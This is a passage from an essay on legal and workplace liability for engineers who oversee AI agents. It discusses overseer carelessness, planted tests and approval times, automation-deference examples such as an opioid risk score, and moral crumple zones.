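Overseers may take less care if somebody else pays for the mistakes. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, an expert with little reputation at stake stops checking altogether once the developer is liable, which gives this objection some support.

The objection is strongest against a rule that excuses overseers from everything. Under the division above, an engineer who gives a plain warning only a glance before approving is still at fault. Overseers are excused only for missing what a trained and attentive person would also have missed, which the threat of blame can't make anyone catch.

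It will sometimes be unclear whether an engineer was careless or missed an error that no one could have caught, and a careless engineer might hope to claim the latter. Approval times and the results of planted tests make this harder. They also let the employer encourage care every week, instead of waiting for a disaster that may come once in three years. The threat of a lawsuit probably adds little incentive for employees, who seldom pay the damages. They are more immediately concerned about their jobs and reputations, and in the model an expert with enough reputation at stake may keep checking even when the developer is liable.

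Blaming overseers more can also make oversight worse. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that scores patients for the risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should not replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. Doctors therefore have a reason to follow the score even when they think it is wrong. Similarly, an engineer whose manager complains about every interrupted task will learn to let the agent continue.

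An employer that has to pay for every loss might also take out its frustration on the engineer. That would recreate the moral crumple zone inside the company, where no court would see it. The employer should therefore give other engineers the same prompt in a blind test before disciplining anyone.
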